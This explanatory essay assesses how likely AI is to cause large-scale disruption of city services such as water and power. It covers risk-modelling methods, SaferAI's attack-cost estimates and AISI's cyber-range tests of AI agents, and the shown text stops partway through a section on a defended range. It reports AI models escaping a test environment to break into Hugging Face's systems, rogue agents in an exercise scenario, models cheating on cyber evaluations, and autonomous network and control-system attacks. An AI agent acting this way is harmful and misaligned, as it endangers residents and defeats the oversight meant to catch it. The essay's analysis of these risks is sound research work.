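# How plausible is large-scale disruption of cities by AI?

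## What the scenarios claim and what a city runs on

Large-scale disruption of a city by AI would mean that many residents lose an essential service, such as power, water, telecoms, transport, health care or payments, in substantial part because of an AI system. Governments call these services critical infrastructure. Computers help run nearly all of them, and AI systems have become good at working with computers, so the idea is not absurd on its face. How plausible it is depends on which AI system is involved, what it does to which equipment, and how long the service is out.

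Popular scenarios tend to leave those details out. Antena 3's *Atacurile cibernetice cu inteligență artificială au început deja* (2026), a Romanian retelling of a Financial Times article, describes a typical one. One morning in 2027, email, messaging and online banking have stopped working. Hundreds of organisations are under attack, and thousands of employees cannot get into critical systems. Eventually public transport halts and factories explode, and AI agents turn out to be in command. The story goes from locked-out employees to exploding factories in a single sentence, and most of what can be disputed is in that step.

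RAND, an American policy research institute, built a fuller version for officials to practise on. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise in which officials, former officials and analysts played the US president's security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack has hit driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems; 26 people are dead in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. A week later in the game, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out. The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war, but if a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. A government can hardly do both at once. The exercise assumed the attack would succeed, so it is not evidence that such an attack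 would work, but it does show that "AI attacked the city" can describe several different events. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that RAND's European arm has since put senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France through simulated AI crises.

### Four routes

Most of the recent scenarios concern language models, which are AI systems that engineers train to continue text. Since code and computer commands are also text, the models can write those too. An AI agent is a language model running in a loop with software tools. A program carries out what the model writes and returns the result, and the model then writes the next step. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* (2025), written by the American and Australian cyber-security agencies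 (CISA and ASD's ACSC) with seven partner agencies, defines an agent more broadly as any software that uses AI to process data, make decisions and start actions by itself. It also notes that engineers usually build some randomness into language models, so the same input can produce different outputs, which matters around machinery.

The most common worry is that people will use AI to attack cities. A criminal group or a state's hackers choose the target, and a language model speeds up part of the work, such as finding software flaws or drafting deceptive emails. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, reported that AI was already accelerating attacks on water systems and power plants.

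An AI agent might also attack without being asked to. OpenAI reported that this happened in July 2026, though not to a city service. While trying to solve a test, its models got out of the isolated test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, responded by warning that a swarm of agents might take over the internet within six to twelve months (quoted in Tom's Guide, *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*). Experts in Sabin (2026), *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, doubted that this was feasible.

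People often treat evidence for either of these as evidence for the other, but so far there is more evidence for one than the other. Charl van der Walt of the security company Orange Cyberdefense counted about 7,500 extortion attacks in the first nine months of 2026, according to Adevărul's *„Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești”*, another Romanian summary of the Financial Times article. Only some involved AI, and none of the incidents his team analysed was fully automated and directed by AI. This suggests that people are carrying out the attacks for now, but extortion mostly involves data and money, so the count does not settle what an AI agent could do to a waterworks.

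A utility's own AI can disrupt service by failing, without any attacker. CISA and ASD's ACSC describe several ways it can fail. A model can lose accuracy as the plant around it changes. It can raise false alarms, which tire the staff or stop a healthy process. A language model can produce a plausible reading that no instrument took, and the agencies conclude that utilities should almost certainly not let language models make safety decisions.

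Finally, AI-made falsehoods could disrupt a city even while every pump and cable works. Suppose people receive a convincing forged warning, in the water company's name, that the supply is poisoned. Residents empty the shops of bottled water and jam the emergency lines, or an operator believes the warning and closes a valve. AI produces the text, voice or video, and the damage comes from how people respond.

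CISA divides the risks differently. According to SecurityWeek, a trade news site, its 2024 categories were attacks using AI, attacks on AI systems that support infrastructure, and failures in the design or implementation of AI. There is no separate category for AI agents acting without human direction, or for false information. The second category includes cases where a person tampers with a utility's own AI. The person intends the harm but the installed system causes it, so these cases belong partly with deliberate attacks and partly with failures of installed AI.

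### Local, citywide and regional disruption

The word "disruption" is also too broad. Local disruption means one site or district loses a service for hours. Citywide disruption means most of a city loses an essential service for a day or more. Regional disruption means several cities lose an essential service for about a week or more. Each definition sets both an area and a duration, so a three-hour power cut across a whole city does not count as citywide disruption.

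*The Password Was Still the Factory Default*, a newsletter article by Hammer that draws on US government documents, describes two local examples, both at small American water companies. In November 2023 intruders got into a controller at a pumping station that serves two townships outside Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The operators disconnected the controller and ran the station by hand. In January 2024 attackers reached a control screen in Muleshoe, Texas, and a storage tank overflowed for 30 to 45 minutes. Hammer does not attribute either attack to AI.

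For disruption on a regional scale, there are only scenarios. Snyder's *Time To Get Prepared?* describes one from GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, in which a cyberattack leaves 100 million people without power for a week and costs the American economy $100 billion. According to Snyder, GovAI considers smaller attacks more likely. By comparison, 5,000 people losing water for six hours would amount to 30,000 person-hours without service. GovAI's scenario amounts to 16.8 billion, or 560,000 times as many.

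An attacker can't close that gap just by repeating the same attack. The United States has about 50,000 separate community water systems, according to the official figure Hammer cites, and a method that works on one may not work on another's equipment. The disruption would also have to last. Tanks hold a reserve, crews can operate valves by hand, and a fault they fix in an hour may never affect anyone's tap water. So an intruder who can make a tank overflow has not shown that he can cut off a city's water for a day. Equally, doubting that a swarm could seize the internet is no reason to think that a small town with an exposed pump controller is safe.

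An attack on French supermarkets is hard to classify by scale. On the night of 11 October 2026, hackers interfered with internet-connected refrigeration controllers at hundreds of shops, according to Tom's Guide's *AI researcher warns cyberattacks could take down power, banking and water*. Some units reached 50°C, food spoiled, and a few shops reported fires. Investigators have not confirmed any use of AI. No city is reported to have gone without food, so on these facts the attack was hundreds of local disruptions at once. But a weakness in one common type of device let the attackers hit shops across the country in one night, which you would not expect from simply counting separate companies. Tom's Guide rightly cautions that controlling one type of device does not mean controlling a power grid or a water utility.

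### From the treatment works to a flat

Supplying tap water uses most of the kinds of equipment that the scenarios involve. At a treatment works, water from a river or reservoir goes through settling tanks and filters and receives a dose of disinfectant, usually chlorine. The right dose depends on the water's quality and flow, which change through the day. A sensor measures the chlorine level and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer. The PLC compares the reading with a target, called the set point, and speeds up or slows down the dosing pump. The pump is an actuator, the part that acts on the process. In other systems, the actuator might be a valve, a motor or a circuit breaker.

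Together the three form a control loop. The 2023 guide to securing such equipment from NIST, the US standards institute, gives cycle times for these loops ranging from milliseconds to minutes. People cannot reliably keep up that pace, which is one reason for having the controllers.

Large pumps then push the treated water into the mains and up to tanks on high ground, from which it runs down to the districts. The pumping stations and tanks have their own controllers and often no staff. The company monitors them all from one room using SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), software that collects readings from many sites, displays them and sends commands back. In one layout that NIST describes, the control centre collects data from each site at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, and can send new set points.

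SCADA supervises the equipment and the PLC controls it locally, so the pumps can keep running if the control-room screens go blank. Losing sight of the pumps is still serious, and the operators will probably send someone to check on them. An intruder who can change what the PLC does, or send commands through SCADA as if he were an operator, is in a much stronger position than one who has only blanked the screens. Operators also answer alarms, notice readings that make no sense, and run the equipment themselves in manual mode, as the staff at Aliquippa did.

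Some processes also have a safety system, which uses its own sensors and switches to bring the process to a safe state when a reading passes a limit, regardless of the main controls. NIST associates the most formal kind with chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites. A waterworks may have something simpler, such as a switch that turns off the dosing pump when the water stops flowing. Engineers traditionally kept safety systems physically separate from the control network, although some modern designs let the two communicate. Safety systems protect people and machinery, but they can interrupt the water supply even when they work correctly, because the safe state of a pump is often off.

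A tall block of flats may need its own booster pump, because the pressure in the street main may not be enough to lift water to the top floors. In a modern building, the system that runs the heating, lighting and door locks may also control that pump. Almost every step in supplying water, from the river to the tap, needs electricity, so a power failure can also interrupt the water supply.

The controllers, SCADA and safety equipment are operational technology (OT), meaning computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. The water company also has information technology (IT), the office computers, servers and networks that handle data such as email, payroll and bills. If criminals lock the billing server, the bills go out late but the water keeps running, at least for a while. But companies rarely keep OT and IT entirely separate. In an example from NIST, the office network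 has access to the control centres, and engineers can log in to distant sites to find faults.

AI is already present in both the business networks and the systems that run the machinery. CISA and ASD's ACSC place language models and agents mostly in the business networks, where they may work on data exported from the machinery. Language models don't usually control physical processes such as chlorine dosing. The agencies also describe smaller predictive models closer to the pumps, which look for early signs of equipment failure.

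### What an attack would need

Suppose that someone wants to leave most of a city without water for a day, and means to use AI to do it. Several things have to go right for the attacker:

1. The AI system has to be capable of the technical work, such as finding a weakness in a network, getting in and avoiding notice.
2. That work has to lead to the machinery. Access to the billing server is not access to the pumps.
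3. Commands to the machinery have to produce a physical effect that harms the service, in spite of the operators and any safety system.
4. The failure has to spread from one station to most of the city, either because the attacker repeats it or because one failure sets off others.
5. It has to last longer than the water in the tanks, and longer than the crews need to restore the supply by hand.
6. Somebody has to be willing to do it, with the people, money and patience to see it through.

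Writers on the subject usually concentrate on the beginning of this list. BlueDot, an organisation that teaches courses on AI safety, is a typical example. It says that an attacker must gain access, develop an attack, plant it, evade detection and carry it out, and it recognises that this takes knowledge of the physical process as well as the software, including how to make a generator overload. Yet nearly all of its evidence that AI is lowering the barrier concerns software flaws, deceptive emails and office networks. That evidence is relevant to capability and to part of the route to the machinery, but there is very little in it about whether the water would stop, or for how long.

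The other three routes need fewer of these links, or different ones. An agent acting on its own needs no willing person, but something in its training or task has to lead it to target the pumps and persist. The utility may already have granted access to AI it has installed. A forged warning about poison requires no access to machinery, but enough people must believe it before the water company can correct it.

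## How the likelihood of a disruption scenario is worked out

No known attack using AI has left most of a city without water for a day, so nobody can estimate the likelihood by counting past cases. Engineers have the same difficulty with reactor meltdowns. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) is the classic account of how they deal with it. It describes a risk analysis as answering three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? The risk is the full list of scenarios, each with its probability and amount of damage.

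Kaplan and Garrick disliked the common formula "probability times consequence". Multiplying them gives the average damage, which can make a rare catastrophe look the same as a frequent nuisance. For example, GovAI's week-long American blackout would cause 560,000 times as many person-hours of disruption as a six-hour water cut for 5,000 people. If the water cut happened every year and the blackout had a 1 in 560,000 chance each year, the averages would be equal, but no government would plan for them in the same way.

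The risk to a city can be described by a curve that gives, for each level of damage, the probability of suffering at least that much. Suppose a city's chance of disruption in a year is 20% at the local scale, 1% at the citywide scale and 0.05% at the regional scale (the numbers are invented). Its chance of citywide disruption or worse is then 1.05%, and its chance of any disruption is 21.05%. Much of the disagreement about AI and cities seems to come from people looking at different parts of this curve. Attacks on small sites can become common while the loss of a whole city's water remains very unlikely.

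For Kaplan and Garrick, a frequency is how often something happens over many trials, while a probability expresses how confident someone is, given what they know. Analysts can therefore still use probabilities when data are scarce, and have nothing else to use when there are no data. Kaplan and Garrick also wanted analysts to show how unsure they were of the frequencies by drawing a family of curves instead of one. A single figure leaves out this uncertainty, so a reader can't tell whether "1%" comes from thousands of recorded pump failures or from an afternoon's discussion.

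No list of scenarios is ever complete, which Garrick later called the most prominent criticism of quantitative risk analysis. The 1981 remedy was to add a category for everything nobody has thought of yet, and to estimate its probability from the fact that nothing in it has happened so far. This evidence is weak for AI, because capable AI agents have been around for not much more than three years. Laplace's rule of succession, an old rule of thumb, illustrates this. It starts by treating every possible yearly probability as equally plausible. After *n* years without the event, it puts the chance for the next year at 1/(*n* + 2), which is about 2% after fifty years and 20% after three. The 20% is not a credible estimate, because three years without a disaster are little evidence either way and the figure mostly reflects the starting assumption.

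### Working back from the damage

An analyst can build a scenario forward from one event, such as a stolen password, using an event tree that branches wherever a safeguard might work or fail. The analyst can also work backward from the damage, using a fault tree to find the combinations of failures that could cause it.

The threshold for citywide disruption is reached if most residents lose their water for a day. For that to happen, water must stop leaving the treatment works or stop reaching the districts, and the tanks must run out before crews restore the flow by hand. The probability is higher because either failure is enough, but lower because the tanks must also run out. Working backwards from the outcome also helps to discard irrelevant evidence. The theft of a million customer records, for example, is a serious crime, but it is not one of the events that would lead to this outcome.

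Hazard analysis applies similar thinking to control equipment. In one common form, engineers go through the commands that a controller can give and ask what happens if a command is missing, comes when it should not, comes at the wrong time, or lasts too long. If a large pump stops when it should be running, the pressure falls, and whether anyone notices at home depends on how full the tank is. The same analysis covers accidents and attacks, because the engineers do not need to know what stopped the pump, whether an intruder, a worn sensor, a tired operator or a faulty AI tool. But it does not estimate how likely any of these causes is. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, it describes a hazard, which is a source of danger, and someone has to add probabilities before it describes a risk.

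### The reasonable worst case

Governments planning for emergencies tend to start from the damage as well. The best-known British example is the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the public version of a classified assessment. For each risk, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario". The government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines this as the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. Officials score the scenario's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, and panels of outside experts challenge the result. The purpose is to decide how much to prepare. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) uses a similar method for disease and states that such scenarios are not predictions of what is most likely to happen.

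The 2026 register has a new scenario close to the one in question here. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes an attacker getting into a water company's operational technology and planting destructive software, which leaves the company unable to see or control its systems. Supply to a large population suffers, and recovery could take several months. Officials put the likelihood at 5–25%, which they call "highly unlikely", and the impact at "moderate", which allows for up to 200 deaths.

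The government scores the likelihood of malicious risks over two years and of other risks over five, because attackers' intentions and methods change faster. A 5–25% chance over two years is roughly 2.5–13% a year, but over five years it is only about 1–6% a year. An attack and an accident can therefore appear in the same square of the government's chart even though the attack is more than twice as likely in any given year. The top of the band is also five times the bottom, so people can agree on a score and still disagree widely about the likelihood.

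The 5–25% likelihood covers the attack in the water scenario whether or not AI is involved, so it is not the probability that AI will cause it. The guide separately mentions that AI can make cyberattacks faster and easier to launch, but the published score does not show how much of the likelihood is due to that. Working that out would require one estimate with AI and another without it.

### SaferAI's risk model

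SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, has tried to produce such a pair of estimates. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from an amateur diverting company invoices to a state stealing missile designs. For each kind, they multiplied four factors:

expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

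Murray and colleagues' fullest example is ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment. In the version without AI, ten criminal groups each attack 200 small companies a year, 6.4% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim about $800,000, for a total of about $102 million a year. Recovery accounts for $650,000 of the cost per victim. The average ransom adds only $165,000 because Murray and colleagues assume that 70% of victims refuse to pay.

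The 6.4% is itself a product. Murray and colleagues divided each attack into steps, using a standard catalogue of what attackers do, such as gaining access, moving from one machine to another and evading detection. They assumed that an attacker has to succeed at every step they included. The probability of success is then

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2) × …

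where the vertical bar means "given that". The condition is important. The probability for step 3 is not how often attackers in general manage it, but how often those who have already got through steps 1 and 2 do.

Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, to link what an AI system can do in a test to what it would do for a criminal. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench consists of real flaws in real software. They asked experts to suppose that attackers had an AI system able to solve tasks up to a certain difficulty, and to estimate how large each factor would then be. The estimates assume that no working safeguards restricted the attackers' use of the AI.

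The answers came from a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates separately, discuss their reasons and then revise. Of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached, nine took part. For each factor and each difficulty level, the experts gave a best guess and the lowest and highest plausible values, and said how confident they were that the true value lay within that range. One scenario needed 50 such sets of estimates from each expert, and the whole process took weeks or months.

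That was too slow to repeat for every scenario, so the nine experts considered only ransomware against small companies. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. One human expert looked through the results for implausible values.

The last stage is Monte Carlo sampling. A computer picks one expert, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, multiplies the values and records the result. After many thousands of repetitions, the records show how widely the result could vary if the experts' ranges are right. Each draw uses only one expert's values because someone who expects many attackers may also expect them to do more damage, and mixing experts would lose the link between those estimates.

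#### The two power-grid scenarios

Two of the nine scenarios concern infrastructure. In both, the attackers are among the leading cyber organisations. Past examples at this level are groups linked to states such as Russia and China. The attackers move from an American electricity company's office network into its control systems and cut off the power. In one scenario, the target is a mid-size regional company with about 500,000 customers, and tens of thousands of them lose power for several hours to several days. In the other, the target is a company with seven to nine million customers across several states, and about one million of them lose power.

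The million customers in Murray and colleagues' scenario are spread over three grid regions, and their summary of it does not give a duration. They measure harm in dollars, so an outage could score very high on their scale even if it did not cut power to most of any one city for a day.

In their results for these scenarios, the number of groups attacking large grid companies grows faster as AI improves than the number attacking small ones, which might mean that AI encourages attackers to choose bigger targets. But the number of successful attacks per year grows less for the large companies than for the small ones. Even so, the simulated experts expected attacks on large companies to become more likely to succeed as AI improves. They reasoned that the AI of October 2025 could not give meaningful help with sophisticated software exploits, but that an AI that could solve the hardest benchmark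 tasks probably could. Models have advanced a great deal since then, so the estimates for an AI that solves the hardest tasks are probably more relevant now.

Simulated experts estimated AI's effect on these two scenarios, and only one human expert checked the results. There is reason to doubt the simulated experts' estimates. For ransomware attacks on small companies, where human experts also gave estimates, the two groups' probabilities differed by only 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When the estimates are multiplied together, the two groups' results for how much AI increases the total damage could differ by more than a factor of ten.

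With the simulated experts' estimates, giving attackers the AI of 2025 oddly appeared to reduce the expected damage in two of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues think this is partly because the language model tended to give narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the original ones, which removed the expensive extremes and lowered the average. The human experts were not always consistent either. One estimated a factor with AI at a third of its starting value without AI, apparently because they overlooked that value.

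In the other seven scenarios, AI increased the expected damage. Murray and colleagues had included only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a difference, which makes this result less informative. They call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They publish the numbers so that other specialists can see which estimates they disagree with. This is an advantage over surveys that ask experts for a single overall probability of disaster, in which two people can give the same answer for incompatible reasons.

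### An example with invented numbers

The way the factors multiply is informative even when nobody knows their values. Suppose that an attempt to cut off most of a city's water for a day has five steps, with these invented probabilities, each assuming that the earlier steps have succeeded:

| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Get into the water company's office network | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Get from there to the control equipment | 0.3 | 0.8 |
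| Stop the flow of water, despite operators and safety systems | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Make the failure spread to most of the city | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Keep it going for a day | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **All five** | **0.0003** | **0.00144** |

Without AI, three attempts in 10,000 succeed. In this example, AI makes the first two steps much easier but doesn't help with the rest, which raises the chance of success by a factor of 4.8. Even if AI made both steps certain to succeed, the chance would rise only by a factor of 6.7, because the later steps would still stop most attempts. Helping with a later step can do more. If AI raised the chance of keeping the water off for a day from 0.1 to 0.7, that alone would make success seven times as likely.

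Capability tests mostly concern the first two steps, so impressive results in them do not translate directly into a prediction about a city. Someone who dismisses the whole scenario also needs to defend the small numbers at the bottom of the table.

The number of attempts has no such limit. A hundred attempts a year without AI would give 0.03 expected successes, or about one every 33 years. Ten times as many attempts would give 0.3 a year. If AI also improves the first two steps as in the table, the number rises to 1.44 a year, or 48 times the figure without AI. So AI that only makes attacks cheaper, and so more frequent, could matter more than AI that is very good at breaking into networks.

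That assumes the thousandth attempt is as likely to work as the first. But new attackers may be less skilled, and water companies would probably react to a surge in attacks. Some limits may also have nothing to do with software. In the ransomware study, some experts argued that the hardest part of joining the trade is getting an established gang to accept you, which AI does not change. The number of attempts per attacker was not the largest source of change in any of Murray and colleagues' nine scenarios. The simulated experts thought that more attempts would increase the risk of arrest, and that attackers would lack the infrastructure to make them.

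### How the numbers can mislead

Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps gives the right answer only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose an attack has two steps, and one attacker in ten is an expert who always succeeds at both, while the other nine always fail at both. Each step then has an average success rate of 0.1, and multiplying these averages gives 0.01. The true probability is 0.1, because anyone who gets through the first step is an expert and will also get through the second. Similarly, a group that has reached a waterworks' control equipment is probably patient and well funded, so it should have a better chance than an average hacker at the remaining steps.

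People find it hard to adjust for this, and the problem gets worse as they list more steps. Ten steps with a probability of 0.8 each multiply to only 0.11. A sceptic can make almost any event look improbable by dividing it into enough steps and giving each a modest-sounding chance of failure. Murray and colleagues limit the number of steps to 14, but this means asking harder questions. If attackers have to move between machines several times, the expert has to give a single probability for all those moves together.

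They also treat every step as either a success or a failure, but real attacks can partly succeed. An intruder who leaves traces while getting in may still carry on, but is more likely to be caught later. This matters for a city because an attack meant to stop all its water might stop only a third of it.

The starting figures are also weak. Attackers don't publish their failures, and victims often conceal attacks or never notice them, so the success rate of an attempt is largely guesswork even for ransomware, which is common. There are only a handful of cases of attacks on power grids. The method fails altogether for a kind of attack that has never happened. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers sabotaging a uranium plant. The number of such attacks today is zero, so multiplying it by any estimate of AI's effect still gives zero. An AI agent attacking a city's water on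 its own initiative would raise the same difficulty, so we can learn very little about that possibility from the nine scenarios.

Neither benchmark covers pumps, valves or circuit breakers, or tests whether an AI can deceive an employee. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that some of their matches are poor. They linked success at extracting a ransom to Cybench because it contains cryptography puzzles, which have little to do with negotiating. The match is probably even worse for the later steps of a grid attack, which require an understanding of electricity as well as software.

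A vivid story can make a scenario seem too likely, which is the opposite of the error a long list of steps can cause. "A cyberattack cuts off a city's water" has to be at least as likely as "in March, a criminal gang uses an AI agent to cut off a city's water, and the hospitals close", because the second describes one way the first could happen. Yet the longer version can feel more likely because it is easier to imagine, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. This fallacy makes the 2027 scenario, with its locked-out employees and exploding factories, seem more likely, as it does any worst case that planners have written out in detail. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps helps correct the error, because each added detail either lowers the total or leaves it unchanged.

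The table above shows only one route, but a real attacker can look for others. In *AI-Based Vulnerability Assessment Capability and Cyber Attack Graph Analysis*, Herttuainen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026) map the possible paths through a network and calculate the chance that at least one of several flaws in a program will let an attacker through. That chance is 1 minus the probability that all of them fail. If a program has 20 flaws and each has a 0.1 chance of working, independently of the others, the attacker has a 0.88 chance of getting through.

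The calculation uses rough inputs. It divides each flaw's score on a standard severity scale by the maximum and treats the result as a probability, which it is not. It also assumes that connected programs can always reach each other, for lack of realistic data on the links. So it is better for comparing weak points than for predicting an attack. The flaws may not be independent either, since one alarm or well-placed barrier can defeat many attempts at once. Still, the calculation shows how a list of obstacles can make a target look safer than it is, if the attacker needs to find only one way round each.

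Attackers can often choose among cities as well as among routes. Suppose a city has a 0.03% chance of losing its water to an attack in a given year. Its officials might reasonably worry more about burst mains. But if 1,000 cities each have that chance, independently, there is a 26% chance that at least one will lose its water that year.

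## What a language model can and cannot do through a computer network

A language model produces text, which does nothing to a pump or a server until another program acts on it. In an AI agent, that program is called a harness. The harness gives the model a goal and a list of tools it may use, extracts commands from the model's text, and runs them on an ordinary computer. It then adds each result to the text the model is continuing, and this loop can repeat thousands of times.

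Suppose an engineer at a water company asks an agent why the level in a tank looks wrong. The model writes a database query for last night's readings, and the harness runs it and returns the results. The readings stopped changing at 2 a.m., so the model writes another query, about the sensor. A few rounds later it may write a command to lower the tank's set point. The command is text, and it can change the set point only if certain conditions outside the model are met. The harness must have a tool that can send the command, its account must have permission to change the setting, and a network path must connect it to the tank's control system.

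A pump may still be at risk, because attackers can sometimes supply what is missing. Much of hacking consists of gaining permissions that nobody meant to grant, by stealing a password or exploiting a software flaw. A network path may exist without the company knowing about it. A person can also do without the harness by copying commands from a chatbot and running them by hand.

A good harness can make a model much better at hacking. The consultancy Booz Allen ranked 18 models by hacking ability, and Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th, 67 points behind Claude Mythos. Sonnet 5 rivalled Mythos when paired with a harness built for attacks, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier AI as the Attacker* (2026) concludes that the risk depends on the model, harness, tools and degree of autonomy together. A test of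 a model in a simple harness may therefore greatly understate what an attacker could do with that model.

A language model doesn't have to write every command itself to breach a network. HSToday's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show How AI Can Autonomously Hack Enterprise Networks* describes an experiment in which a language model planned the attack and left the tasks to other agents, some of which were ordinary programs. Together they repeated the main steps of the breach at Equifax, an American credit bureau, on a realistic test network.

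An agent can also observe only what its tools return. If it closes a valve, it may get a message that the valve has closed. If a crew then opens the valve by hand and no sensor reports it, the agent cannot detect the change.

### Fast machinery and slow models

When a tree falls on a power line, a device called a protective relay has to detect the fault and trip a circuit breaker within tens of milliseconds. A call to a large language model might take two seconds, and the relay would have finished by then. A model this slow can't do the relay's job, or react to the relay quickly enough to act before it finishes.

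This delay limits an attacker less than it might seem, because a model with enough access can set in advance what fast equipment will do. Engineers have always run power grids this way, since people can't react in 20 milliseconds either. The model can change a setting or write the program that a PLC runs. The PLC then repeats that program at its own speed without calling the model again, so a harmful instruction that takes ten minutes to write can still take effect in milliseconds.

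Many of a city's processes are slow. A large water tank takes hours to drain, so an agent that checked the level every few seconds would have ample time to respond. For such processes, a model's speed should be compared with that of the operators, and models compare well. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that in one lab test on real industrial devices, a model got from the edge of the network into the control zone in just over 16 minutes.

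Robots are a harder test of direct physical control. In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had nine language models drive a simulated humanoid robot through ten household and industrial tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Laurente-Ticong explains in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that the models wrote code to direct the robot while a separate controller kept it balanced, so here too a faster system made the rapid adjustments. All nine models could steer the robot around packages in a warehouse, but none got any laundry into a washing machine, and together they placed five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher.

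Models did worse on longer tasks. Báo Mới's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* reports that in another simulated test that month, none of nine models completed any of 16 full workflows, such as preparing a drink, while controlling a robot with a realistic body. When the models controlled free-floating grippers, the best one completed five.

Some of the slowness comes from the harness. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, has to stop for seconds at a time to work out its next movement. But Laurente-Ticong also describes an experiment with real robotic arms in which new control software let Astra send several commands without waiting for another model call. The model was unchanged, but the median time to stand three bottles upright fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, and the success rate rose from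 five in ten to ten in ten.

The pumps and many of the valves at a waterworks already have motors, so an agent that cannot handle objects could still stop a pump if it had access to the controls. But it could not turn a valve that has only a handwheel, or prevent a crew from turning one.

### The office network and Cooling Tower

Testers can measure whether a model can find its own way through a network. The most informative public results come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. Its simpler tests are puzzles in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a single system. No model could solve the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

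AISI also estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. A task's length is the time a human expert would need, which AISI takes from timed attempts for over a third of the tasks and from experts' guesses for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI put the horizon's doubling time at 8 months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026. The horizon would grow almost threefold in a year at the earlier rate and almost sixfold at the later one.

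Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, but AISI could not say by how much. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, with the longest taking 12, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. For these scores, AISI limited the models to 2.5 million tokens per task (a token is a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes). Without the limit, models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a time horizon.

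Puzzles test one skill at a time, but an intruder has to combine many, so AISI built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising or measuring attacks. One, The Last Ones, is an office network of about 20 machines in four sections. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. The other, Cooling Tower, is an industrial control system that takes seven steps to attack. In both, AISI planted the weaknesses, arranged them in a sequence and gave the model its initial access.

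*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens, the oldest completed an average of 1.7 steps on the office range and the newest 9.8. Raising the limit to 100 million tokens, which requires no special skill from the person running the test, improved results by up to 59%. On Cooling Tower, the newest models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run got past the third.

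In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the office range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It failed on Cooling Tower, but AISI noted that it had got stuck in the IT part of that range, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it could attack industrial equipment. GPT-5.5 finished the office range in 2 of 10 attempts later that month, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and also failed on Cooling Tower.

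Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reported the first completions of Cooling Tower, which came in May. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and the office range in 6 of 10. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. But the best result on Cooling Tower had risen from three steps to all seven within a few months.

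Progress can look sudden partly because the attacks have many steps, so a small gain in reliability at each step can double the number of completed attacks. If all 32 steps in the office range were equally hard and independent, a model would need a success rate of about 96% per step to finish in 3 of 10 attempts, and about 98% to finish in 6 of 10. The same rough calculation gives 84% per step for Cooling Tower, which suggests that its steps were harder for the model. These figures are only illustrative, because real steps differ in difficulty and a model can retry some of them.

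Neither range had defenders, so a model could set off alarms without consequence. AISI said the results did not show how models would do against defended, real-world systems. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so some of the recorded successes may have come from shortcuts the testers did not intend.

### A network with stronger defences

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate sections for the offices, the administrators and the researchers. Internal traffic is encrypted or signed, and software automatically looks for malicious activity on each machine. AISI gave the model one goal, to take administrative control of the research section, and planted no route through the range.

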